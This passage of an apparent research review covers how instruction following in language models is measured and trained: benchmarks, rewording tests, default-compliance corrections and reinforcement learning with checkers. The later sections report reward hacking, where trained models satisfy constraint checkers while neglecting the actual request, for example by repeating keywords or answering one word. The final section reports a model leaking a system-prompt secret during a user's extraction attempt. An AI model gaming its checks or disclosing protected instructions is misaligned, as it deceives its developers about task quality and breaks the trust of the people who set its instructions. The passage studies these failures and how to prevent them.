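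Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied the method to more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The leaderboard combines IFEval with five tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. The researchers compared six possible structures. Six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark, fitted the data worst. A single general ability fitted better. They preferred a structure that combines a general ability with a specific one for each benchmark:

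P(pass) = σ(a × g + c × s − b)

Here *g* is the model's general ability, *s* is its ability specific to that benchmark, and *b* is the difficulty of the item. The values *a* and *c* set how much the item depends on each ability, and σ converts the result into a probability.

General ability increased by 1.05 units for every tenfold increase in parameters. The ability specific to IFEval hardly changed with size (−0.08), but it was 1.82 units higher in models tuned to follow instructions. IFEval therefore measures something beyond general ability, and that part depends mainly on training. This fits the recent IFEval scores, in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters beat one with 750 billion.

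The analysis treats IFEval as a single block, so it cannot show whether following length, keyword and format constraints requires separate abilities. Part of the IFEval factor may also reflect the form of the test, because IFEval requires free text while most of the other benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. Many of the models are variants of the same few originals, so they are not independent examples.

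As a check, the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random and repeated the analysis. The more flexible structures still fitted well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the groups in any taxonomy are right. A proposed set of constraint categories would have to fit clearly better than random groups of the same size.

Vasileva applied a related method, item response theory, to her 15 language models. She fitted a Rasch model, in which the chance of passing a prompt depends only on the difference between a language model's overall ability and the prompt's difficulty. The resulting ranking matched the ranking by pass rate exactly. A Rasch model always ranks test-takers who answer the same items by the number they pass, so the match is not evidence of a single ability. A more flexible version did not produce stable estimates with so few language models.

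Senthil Kumar's experiment is better evidence against a single ability, because one change to the same model improved some types and worsened others. However, the planning and precision groups are not IFEval's own categories, and the difference in length accounts for much of the contrast. The leaderboard data that Hardy and colleagues used could support a more direct test, since they include answers from thousands of models to individual IFEval prompts. Researchers could analyse the 25 types separately and compare IFEval's nine groups, Senthil Kumar's three and random groups to see which grouping best predicts the constraints that models fail together.

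## Reworded instructions and instructions that go against habit

A model can meet a constraint without showing that it follows instructions well. It may succeed with one wording but fail when a user phrases the request differently. It may also do what the instruction asks without needing to be told, as in the IFEval prompt that limited a short factual answer to fewer than 487 words. Researchers have tested for both problems by rewording prompts, withholding instructions, and asking for things models do not normally do.

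### Passing every version of a prompt

In their pilot study of word limits, Dong and colleagues found that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many prompts. They then built IFEval++, which tests each of IFEval's 541 prompts in ten versions: the original and nine "cousin prompts" that a language model wrote. Each original has three cousins of each kind:

- **Rephrasing:** the wording changes but the request does not. A blog post "with at least 400 words" becomes an article that "should be at least 400 words long".
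- **Added distractor:** the prompt gains a compatible constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The checker ignores it and marks only the original constraints.
- **Reconfiguration:** the details of a constraint change, so "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". If there is nothing to adjust, as with an answer in JSON, the task changes instead.

The metric, reliable@k, gives a group of *k* versions a score of 1 if the model passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average across the 541 groups for six of the 46 models.

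| Model | Original prompt | All ten versions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 58.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

Some of the fall is inevitable. If GPT-5 passed each version independently 95.9% of the time, it would pass all ten in only 66% of groups. Its actual score of 78.4% is higher, so the fall does not show that GPT-5 depended on IFEval's exact wording.

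Adding a single rephrased version tests wording better. GPT-5 passed both the original and one rephrasing in 93.3% of groups, so rewording turned a pass into a failure on only 2.6% of prompts. For Qwen3 0.6B, rewording did this on 10.5% of prompts, nearly a fifth of those it had originally passed. Familiar wording therefore seems to matter much more for the small model.

The other kinds of cousin prompts change more than the wording. Distractors give the model more to do, and reconfigured prompts can set a stricter requirement, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400". Llama 3.3 70B passed the original and all three rephrasings in 88.9% of groups, compared with 80.0% for distractors and 80.6% for reconfigured prompts.

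A model can also fail when nothing in the prompt has changed. When Dong and colleagues gave models each prompt ten times with random sampling, Qwen3 8B passed all ten times on 71.0% of prompts and Llama on 85.6%. These results are not directly comparable with those for the cousin prompts, because the models answered those without random sampling. Still, they suggest that many of Qwen3's passes were already close to failures.

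Scores by constraint type can show whether failures are concentrated in a few prompts. Six leading models averaged almost the same pass rate on lowercase answers (93.0%) as on JSON answers (92.5%), but they passed all ten versions in 76.3% of the lowercase groups and only 56.8% of the JSON groups. The lowercase failures were concentrated in fewer groups, so a developer could start by looking for what those prompts have in common. Judging by the percentages, there were only 17 JSON groups, so a larger test is needed to check this difference.

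Many of the failures do not reflect a lack of ability. With three attempts at each prompt and a program to pick out a passing answer, Qwen3 4B met the constraints in all ten versions more often than Llama did with one attempt.

### Compliance without the instruction

A researcher can check whether a model would have complied anyway by running the prompt without the constraint, then use the result to correct the pass rate. Rewording the instruction cannot provide this information.

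Suppose that a share *d* of answers comply without the instruction and a share *p* comply with it. If the instruction never makes a compliant answer fail, it changed *p* − *d* of the answers, out of the 1 − *d* that needed changing:

corrected rate = (p − d) ÷ (1 − d)

Cohen's kappa has the same form but uses chance agreement instead of default compliance. The table shows the correction for two invented categories, with 100 prompts per constraint.

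| Constraint | Met without the instruction | Met with it | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 words | 95% | 97% | 40% |
| Under 50 words | 10% | 55% | 50% |
| **Length overall** | 52.5% | 76% | 49% |
| Bulleted list | 30% | 72% | 60% |
| Answer in JSON | 0% | 74% | 74% |
| **Format overall** | 15% | 73% | 68% |

The model scores slightly higher on length than on format before the correction, but much lower after it. The 500-word limit had raised the length score because the model almost always stayed under 500 words even without being told to.

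The corrected rate is unreliable when default compliance is high, because few answers need to change. For the 500-word limit, only five answers needed to change and two did, which gives the 40%. Reporting the default rate next to the ordinary score is therefore safer than publishing the corrected rate alone.

### Rules that oppose the default

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, used a simpler form of this correction for coding agents, which edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks. They sorted rules by whether models tend to follow them unasked, then calculated a separate score for the rules that oppose the default:

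against-prior accuracy = passes on opposing rules ÷ all pass or fail verdicts on opposing rules

In the invented example, this method would leave out the 500-word limit and score length at 55%.

The benchmark has 60 coding tasks that run over several turns. Its rules appear where a working agent would find them, such as in the system prompt, a project file or a tool description. Twelve models attempted each task three times, which produced 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on 256 rules. The table shows five of the models.

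| Model | All rules | Rules that oppose the default | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

Across the 12 models, accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% on all rules and from 66.1% to 78.6% on opposing rules. Every model scored lower on opposing rules than overall, by an average of 5.8 points. The gap between opposing rules and the rest is larger, because opposing rules account for about half of the verdicts in the overall score. The published averages imply that models followed about 72% of opposing rules and 84% of the others.

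Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook GPT-5.5 when only opposing rules counted, but the benchmark is too small to reliably separate models with similar scores. The evidence is stronger that models in general do worse on opposing rules. A language model helped decide 87% of the verdicts, and it agreed with a replacement judge on only 62% of a sample. But among the rules that only programs checked, every model still did worse on the opposing ones, by an average of 13.1 points.

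The labels are a weaker part of the method. To find the default, Huang and colleagues had nine models attempt tasks without the rule and assigned a label if at least five behaved the same way. Only 44.1% of the verdicts on opposing rules use a label from this test. Another 46.5% use labels from earlier curation, and the origin of the rest is unknown. With only the labels from this test, the average gap roughly doubled, to 11.8 points.

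A majority label can also be wrong for a particular model. If six of the nine models omit a summary of their changes, a rule requiring a summary is labeled as opposing the default, even for a model that always writes one.

Rules that go against an agent's habits may also be harder for other reasons. For example, a rule that requires an extra test after every edit goes against the habit of an agent that normally skips the test, but it also adds work. Since the two scores cover different rules, the gap between them reflects both habit and any such difference in difficulty.

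### Reversing the conventions of training

Huang and colleagues identified defaults mainly from behaviour and earlier labels. *Inverse IFEval* instead started from conventions, such as tidy formatting and correct spelling, in the example answers that developers use to train models, and wrote instructions that reverse them. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, fall into eight types. The table gives the English scores for o3 and two versions of Qwen3 235B: Thinking, which reasons before it answers, and Instruct, which does not.

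| Type | What the model has to do | o3 | Thinking | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Notice that none of the answers offered is right | 57% | 6% | 35% |
| Intentional textual flaws | Make a set number of typing errors | 88% | 57% | 36% |
| Code without comments | Leave out the usual explanatory notes | 83% | 80% | 85% |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 68% | 58% | 22% |
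| Deliberately incorrect answers | Get exactly five of ten easy questions right | 79% | 58% | 22% |
| Instructional induction | Avoid the stock solution to a familiar kind of problem | 71% | 40% | 47% |
| Mid-turn modification | Follow instructions that change partway through | 85% | 65% | 59% |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a premise that contradicts the facts | 82% | 69% | 52% |
| **Overall** | | 76% | 54% | 40% |

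Qwen3 235B Instruct fell from fifth place on IFEval to fifteenth on this benchmark, so a good IFEval score does not guarantee that a model can depart from convention. The model did well at leaving comments out of code but poorly at unusual formatting, so its problem is not a general inability to override training.

*Inverse IFEval* attributes much of the difference between models to reasoning, which gives them a chance to reconsider their habits. The Thinking version scored much higher on formatting, deliberate errors and wrong answers, but lower on question correction and instructional induction. Developers also train the two versions differently, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

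Question correction is an unusual instruction-following test. In one question, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must calculate how many they produce in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The prompt contains no instruction to reject all four, so a model that picks the nearest option gives a wrong answer without breaking any stated constraint.

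Other types reverse a convention and also add difficulty. To answer exactly five of ten questions correctly, a model has to know the answers, choose which to get wrong and keep count. Qwen3 235B Thinking scored 58% on this type in English and 95% in Chinese, although the benchmark uses translations of the same questions. A habit of answering correctly does not by itself explain such a large difference.

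The benchmark shows that models often fail at these unusual requests. The explanation that training habits cause the failures remains a plausible hypothesis, because the benchmark does not measure what each model does without the instruction or compare models trained with and without a particular convention. The paper does not claim that the requests are useful in themselves, and compares them to the puzzles in an intelligence test, which people rarely meet in daily life.

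### Knowing the task and obeying the instruction

When a model fails to give a deliberately wrong answer, evaluators need to know whether it could have given the right one. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested this by giving models the same question with two different instructions. Under the standard instruction, models had to give the normal answer. Under the non-standard one, they had to choose an incorrect option in a multiple-choice test, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a mathematics problem.

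Their main measure counts only questions that the model answered correctly under the standard instruction:

failure rate = P(correct answer under the non-standard instruction | correct answer under the standard one)

A high rate means that the model could answer correctly and did so despite the instruction not to. The table shows results for five sizes of Qwen3.5, without written reasoning, on science questions (ARC-Challenge), film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) and arithmetic problems (MultiArith). Each figure is an average over three wordings of the instruction.

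| Model | Science: correct | Science: failure rate | Reviews: correct | Reviews: failure rate | Arithmetic: correct | Arithmetic: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 65% | 80% | 82% | 94% | 9% | 61% |
| 2B | 80% | 92% | 85% | 84% | 6% | 22% |
| 4B | 92% | 36% | 89% | 37% | 48% | 20% |
| 9B | 95% | 20% | 90% | 50% | 78% | 5% |
| 27B | 98% | 0.5% | 92% | 9% | 97% | 18% |

The reviews give the clearest evidence that a model can know how to do a task but fail to follow an unusual instruction about it. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy under the standard instruction rose by only ten points, while the failure rate fell from 94% to 9%. The smallest model could usually tell whether a review was positive but almost never reversed its answer.

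Restricting the measure to questions the model had answered correctly avoids counting reversed mistakes as failures to follow the instruction. On another set of short texts, the 27B model labelled 90.2% correctly, so reversing every label as instructed would have made the other 9.8% correct. Under the non-standard instruction, it gave the correct label for 10.0% of texts, but its failure rate was 2.7%.

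A model can have a low failure rate in arithmetic without following the instruction, because a number that is neither the correct answer nor its double does not count as a failure. The 2B model's rate of 22% on MultiArith is especially hard to interpret because the model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems under the standard instruction. Sentiment classification avoids this problem because it has only two labels, so any answer other than the true sentiment is the requested one.

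The smaller models may also be unable to find the answer and then change it without writing anything in between, as the test required. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measure does not identify the cause of a failure. Letting the models write the normal answer before the altered one would help distinguish habit from difficulty with the extra step.

Wording mattered most for the middle-sized models. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9B model failed an average of 57% of the time, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so it must have failed less than 10% of the time with one wording and more than 80% with another. A researcher testing only one wording could have concluded either that the model followed the instruction or that it did not.

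### Default rates in a taxonomy

Category scores are easier to compare when a taxonomy records how often models meet each type of constraint without being asked. In Harness-IF, agents followed 54.5% of the rules in the user's message but between 73.6% and 83.1% of those in other places. Every rule in the user's message opposed the agents' default behavior, while the other places had a mix of rules that did and didn't, so the lower score may reflect the choice of rules rather than a tendency to neglect users' instructions.

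The same record would help designers choose constraints. A constraint type that models meet 95% of the time without being asked can reveal little about instruction following unless the designer makes it stricter. Canaverde and colleagues removed "Answer in proper English" from their pool for this reason. For a company that only wants proper English, though, the ordinary pass rate is still the relevant figure, because the reason an answer complied does not matter to the user.

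Measuring defaults can take little work when programs check the answers, because they can test one answer written without constraints for length, bullet points, required words and many other features at once. The result is only approximate for prompts with several constraints, because one instruction can change how often a model meets another. For example, a model told to stay under 100 words will probably use fewer headings. Withholding one constraint at a time avoids this problem but requires more answers. Evaluators also have to measure the rates separately for each model and kind of task, since a model that rarely uses lists in stories may use them in most of its advice.

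A model's default behaviour can also help explain why it fails an instruction. Suppose a model summarises a report in 140 words when the limit is 100. If its summaries of that report average 145 words without a limit, the instruction had almost no effect, and the developer should check whether the model overlooked it or could not override its habit. If they average 400 words, the model shortened its summary considerably but missed the target, which suggests it has trouble controlling length.

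## Training on some constraints and testing on others

A developer can train a model that breaks word limits to follow them. If the model also gets better at writing a set number of sentences, the two constraint types probably require a shared skill, such as counting. If it gets better only at following word limits, a high benchmark score may reflect little more than practice on the constraint types in that benchmark.

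Researchers call an improvement on untrained types transfer. One way to express its size is to compare it with the gain from direct practice:

transfer = gain on type B from training on type A ÷ gain on type B from training on type B

If training on word limits raises the pass rate for sentence counts from 50% to 60%, and training on sentence counts raises it from 50% to 90%, then transfer is 25%, the 10-point gain divided by the 40-point gain. Most studies report the gain on untrained types but not the gain from training on those types directly.

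### IFBench and its training set

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test models on constraints they were unlikely to have been trained on. Some of its 58 constraint types came from people who use language models, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills. They added most of the constraints to unpublished requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and annotators confirmed that each constraint was compatible with its request. The benchmark has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each.

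| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | Mention at least a set number of different people |
| Ratio | Write two statements for every question |
| Words | Alternate between words with odd and even numbers of syllables |
| Sentence | Make each sentence a set number of words longer than the last |
| Format | Nest brackets at least five levels deep |
| Copy | Copy the words between two positions in the prompt |
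| Custom | Count from 10 to 50 but print only multiples of 7 |

Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning that they had learned to follow its 25 types of constraint rather than constraints in general. But the gap alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because the researchers also chose the new constraints to be challenging. Ten palindromes are harder to fit into an answer than a title in double angle brackets, whether or not a model has been trained on either.

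They also released IFTrain, a set of 29 more constraint types for training, which covers keywords, letter counts, paragraphs, first and last words, punctuation, copying and formatting. They describe these types as separate from those in IFBench, but one type appears in both published lists and several others are very similar.

| Type in IFTrain | Type in IFBench |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a set position in a set sentence | The same |
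| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
| Use no word more than once | Use no word more than a set number of times |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |

A higher IFBench score after training on IFTrain therefore mixes transfer with direct practice.

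### Reinforcement learning with a checker

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those with high rewards. When a program can check the constraints, its verdicts can serve as the reward, an approach known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Pyatkin and colleagues used the following procedure:

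1. Take a request from a public set of training examples and attach one or more constraints from IFTrain and IFEval, avoiding combinations on a list of known conflicts. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts.
2. Have the model write 16 answers to each prompt.
3. Run the checker for each constraint and add up the results, with a weight for each constraint, to get the answer's reward.
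4. Compare the rewards of the answers to the same prompt and adjust the model to make the better ones more likely.
5. Repeat with new prompts. On eight processors, 2,000 rounds took about a day.

The comparison in step 4 comes from an algorithm called GRPO, which calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the prompt) ÷ standard deviation of those rewards

For example, four answers to a prompt with three constraints might meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 of them. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the best answer has an advantage of +1.41, the worst −1.41, and the other two 0. If every answer meets the same number of constraints, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the checkers on that prompt.

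### Gains on unseen types

Training improved three models on both benchmarks. The table gives their scores before and after.

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (before its own RLVR stage) | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |

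Tülu's gains varied widely by group. Its pass rate on the words group rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, but its rate on the count group rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%. Five of the 13 types in the words group closely resemble types in IFTrain, which may explain part of that group's larger gain.

Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did better on IFEval and IFBench than models trained on shorter lists, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Longer lists may teach a model to coordinate requirements, but they also provide more practice per prompt, and the experiment did not separate these two effects.

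To test the effect of variety in training constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues trained on all 29 IFTrain types plus between 5 and 25 types from IFEval. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while the number of IFEval types affected IFBench scores less. They recommend training on a large and varied set, but this result suggests that adding types mainly improved performance on those same types.

Training also transferred incompletely to new values within the same constraint type. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Training on such separate ranges consistently produced lower IFEval scores than training on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test values did as well or better.

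The researchers also trained the model with one IFEval category left out at a time. Leaving out length or keywords lowered the overall IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or detectable format hardly changed it. Tülu already met 94.2% of the format constraints before training, compared with 68.6% of the length constraints, so it had little left to learn about format. It may also have learned case and format indirectly from the remaining constraints. The pass rate on each omitted category would be more informative than the overall score.

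The training method made more difference to scores on familiar constraint types than on new ones. A controlled comparison used the same prompts for RLVR and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. RLVR scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO 79.7%. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts.

Training on constraints in one setting also transferred only partly to another. In IFBench's multi-turn setting, the model has to rewrite an earlier answer to meet a new constraint. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 34.7% on ordinary IFBench prompts after training only on rewriting, 45.9% after training only on ordinary prompts, and 54.8% after training on both.

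Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on documents with constraints on individual sections, on documents with constraints on the whole text, or on a mix of both, which makes it possible to estimate transfer between scopes. Training on sections alone raised the whole-document score from 0.604 to 0.805, and mixed training raised it to 0.896. If the mixed result stands in for direct practice, section training produced about 69% of the gain from direct practice. In the other direction, whole-document training raised the section score from 0.691 to 0.798 and mixed training raised it to 0.919, so the equivalent share was about 47%. The constraint types were largely the same in both kinds of task, so these figures provide little evidence about transfer between categories.

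### The rise in IFBench scores

Scores on IFBench have risen sharply since 2025. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. Artificial Analysis says it runs each of the 294 questions five times. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026) published Artificial Analysis' scores for other leading models, including 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 54.3% and 58.6%.

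A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its general index because the benchmark no longer separated frontier models well enough, but it still tests new models on IFBench.

General ability alone does not explain the rise, because models that were equally capable overall scored differently on IFBench. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had 57 points on the general index in May but differed by at least 18 points on IFBench. Scores also clustered by developer, which suggests that training methods matter. Claude Opus 4.7's low IFBench score does not indicate a general weakness at following instructions, since it followed more rules than GPT-5.5 in the Harness-IF tests of coding agents.

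Training on similar constraints probably explains part of the rise in IFBench scores. IFBench's checkers and training set are public, and developers can now generate new constraint types automatically. For *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly described training recipe, a language model wrote prompts with two to six constraints and a checking program for each constraint. Longer reasoning may also contribute, since *ComplexIF* found that it greatly improved results on IFBench's constraints. Developers of the leading models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed. Testing the models on new constraint types as difficult as IFBench's would show how much of the improvement carries over.

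### Answers that satisfy only the checker

RLVR rewards any answer the checker accepts, even one that neglects the core task. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the task is to find the price cut that would maximise a flower shop's profit, in a response with at least 972 words, several keywords and highlighted sections. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never worked out the price.

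Goldstein and colleagues tracked this process while training Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 rounds and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of the answers received a high reward with fewer than 30 words. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution and limited how often any word could appear, the model received full marks for answering "China".

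In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe four common patterns of reward hacking: copying a placeholder such as "<<title>>" instead of writing a title, filling lists with dummy entries, repeating characters or words to reach a count, and copying section markers without writing the sections. They added a judge model to check whether an answer fulfils the purpose of the request, and rewarded only answers that passed both this check and the constraint checks. On prompts designed to tempt the model into these patterns, the share of hacked answers fell from 14.53% to 7.60%. The test detects only patterns the researchers listed in advance, so other shortcuts may have remained.

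Neglect of the request also appears in released models, though it is less obvious. Yoon and colleagues compared three OLMo 3 models before and after an RLVR stage that included verifiable constraints among other tasks. All three met more constraints afterwards but answered the requests less well.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct the problem with a reward model, a separate model trained to score how good an answer is. If *V* is the reward from the checkers and *S* is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

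- *V* + 1 if *V* is above 0 and *S* is above 7
- *V* − 0.5 if *V* is above 0 and *S* is 7 or lower
- *V* if *V* is 0 or lower

An answer with *V* = 1 therefore receives 2 if the reward model rates it highly and 0.5 if it does not. The correction restored most of the lost quality but lost most of the gain on new constraints. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers to ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 with the checkers alone, but only to 31.6 with the correction. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6% without the correction, but only to 30% with it. The corrected run used half as many answers per prompt, so the comparison is not exact.

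Yoon and colleagues propose a method called CALIF that needs no extra model. It measures how predictable an answer is, word by word, to the original model when that model sees the request without its constraints. A string of keywords is an unlikely response to a question about flower prices, for example. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The predictability of these two answers usually sets a lower and an upper bound:

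| Predictability of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower bound | The checkers' reward |
| Between the bounds | The checkers' reward, plus 0.1 if it is above zero |
| Above the upper bound | 0 |

The upper bound is needed because a model can also make its text predictable by repeating phrases, which happened when the researchers rewarded predictability without a limit. Across five small-model configurations, ordinary RLVR raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered average answer quality from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. With CALIF, the average score rose only to 34.6%, but average quality was 4.6. Some of the larger gain from ordinary RLVR evidently came from answers that met the constraints but did the task less well.

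### Rewarding required content

LIFT-Train, by Goldstein and colleagues, instead adds required content to the reward, so a one-word answer scores almost nothing. Its 34,258 examples come from the same program as LIFT-Bench but cover different topics. The table compares Qwen2.5 7B before training with versions trained for 180 rounds on each set.

| Benchmark | Before | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
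| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench (English) | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

LIFT-Train prevented the collapse in length. The median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no sampled answer with fewer than 30 words earned a high reward. The two training sets use different prompts, but a version of LIFT-Train with prompts in IFTrain's style did not lead to a collapse either. The content requirement is therefore a plausible reason for the difference in length.

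The evidence for better instruction following in general is much weaker. LIFT-Train raised the LIFT-Bench score by 39.9 points, but IFBench by only 0.8 and AdvancedIF by only 0.9. LIFT-Bench uses the same scoring method and judge as the training reward, so some of the large gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. IFTrain likewise raised IFBench by 16 points but lowered AdvancedIF by 1.8. Goldstein and colleagues ran IFTrain without the reward-model correction, so the table does not compare LIFT-Train with the best available version of IFTrain.

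### Copying the constraint into the answer

Models can also take a shortcut on content constraints by restating a requirement instead of building it into the text. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, studied this in benchmarks whose constraints come from an existing article. A language model reads the article and lists its features, such as details about students chanting slogans and marching to the state Capitol. Another model must then write an article with all of these features. This second model can do well by rearranging the list and adding transitions.

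The researchers made copying harder in two ways. First, they asked for constraints that two similar articles both met, which produced more general ones, such as opening with students at a protest. Many of these were too easy, and an article written without access to the constraints already met 50% to 60% of them. Second, they substituted harder constraints for the ones that such an article met. They also had a model summarise each answer to a quarter of its length and checked the constraints again, expecting the requirements central to the article to survive. The table gives GPT-5 Mini's results on news articles, with 39 constraints per prompt.

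| Constraints | Met in the article | Met in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| From one article | 89.7% | 48.4% |
| From one article, easy ones replaced | 77.5% | 35.5% |
| From two articles | 95.1% | 65.7% |
| From two articles, easy ones replaced | 78.2% | 46.5% |

After the replacements, constraints from both sources were about equally hard to meet in the full article, but the summary met more of the general ones, which fits the idea that general constraints encourage less copying. The drop from article to summary is a poorer measure of copying, because a short text has room for fewer requirements. GPT-5 Mini met 80.8% of the revised two-article constraints in a full article and 38.5% in the summary of that article. It met only 41.5% when it wrote a short news article directly from the constraints, so most of the drop could be due to length.

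Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on overly specific constraints would reward copying, but they have not tested this or used their summary check as a reward. Their concern also applies to LIFT-Train, where a model could earn credit by paraphrasing each content requirement in the relevant section, which could make the answer longer but not necessarily more thoughtful.

### Transfer between categories

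Training on some constraint types can improve performance on others. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model on length, keyword, format, content and style constraints, with rewards from programs and a judge model. Scores improved on most IFEval types, including some absent from the training data, although the trained types improved more. This suggests that models learn both a shared skill and skills specific to each type.

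A lack of transfer is harder to interpret, because changing the reward can change the result even when the training constraints stay the same. Yoon and colleagues tested Qwen3 1.7B in reasoning mode on ComplexBench before and after training on verifiable constraints.

| Training | Format | Lexical | Semantic | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 54.9% |
| Checkers alone | 55.1% | 56.7% | 57.0% | 50.9% |
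| CALIF | 52.9% | 61.2% | 63.2% | 55.0% |

The lexical and semantic scores fell with checkers alone but rose with CALIF. The losses therefore probably came from neglect of the request rather than from format competing with the other categories.

Positive transfer can also be misleading, because it can make different skills look the same. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained Command R7B only on judged checklists, and the model's IFEval score rose substantially. Its score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, also rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points, although the training included no mathematics. Tone and algebra are different skills, so the training may have improved something broader, such as careful reading or finishing an answer in the requested form.

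Researchers could test a taxonomy directly by training copies of one model, each on a single constraint type, and testing every copy on all the types. The reward would also score performance on the core task, to keep it from getting worse. If length is a real category, training on word limits should improve compliance with sentence counts more than compliance with keyword constraints, after adjusting for how much room each score had to rise. This result still wouldn't show what word limits and sentence counts share, because the two could improve together if the model counts better or if it has learned to check a draft before answering.

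## Tracing a failure to its cause inside the model

A checker examines only the finished answer, so it can show that a 140-word summary broke a 100-word limit but not which step went wrong. Researchers look for that step in the trace, which is the reasoning many models write before they answer, and in the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

### Three stages in the written reasoning

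*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* sorts failures into three stages. It covers conflicts between instructions of different rank, such as a system prompt that requires lowercase and a user's message that asks for capitals. To comply, a model has to find the relevant instructions, decide which take priority, and write an answer that fits the decision. The researchers assign each failure to the first stage that went wrong:

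- **Identification:** the trace omits or misstates an instruction that should have governed the answer.
- **Resolution:** the trace includes the relevant instructions but settles the conflict wrongly, for example by letting the user's message override the system prompt.
- **Realisation:** the trace gets both right, but the answer still breaks the instruction.

The tests used 541 conflicts over rules such as letter case, word counts and required words. In another 1,860 conflicts, a user tried to extract protected information or get around a safety instruction. The researchers put zero, four or eight ordinary exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting message. A program marked the answers, and a judge model read the trace behind each failure and labelled it.

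The stage at which failures were most common depended on the model, the kind of conflict and the length of the conversation. On the rule conflicts, Qwen3.6 35B failed mostly at resolution when nothing separated the two instructions, but identification failures became the most common as the conversation grew longer. Gemma 4 31B shifted in the same direction but failed much less often. On the safety conflicts, Qwen failed mainly at resolution and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly at realisation. In one realisation failure, the system prompt banned a secret code from the answer. The model noted the ban in its trace, but then rewrote the system prompt as pseudocode for the user and included the secret code.

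By definition, a trace that mentions both instructions but misses the conflict between them is a resolution failure. But the researchers' rule for converting the judge's labels into stages counts it as an identification failure. Some of the identification failures in long conversations may therefore be missed conflicts rather than forgotten instructions.

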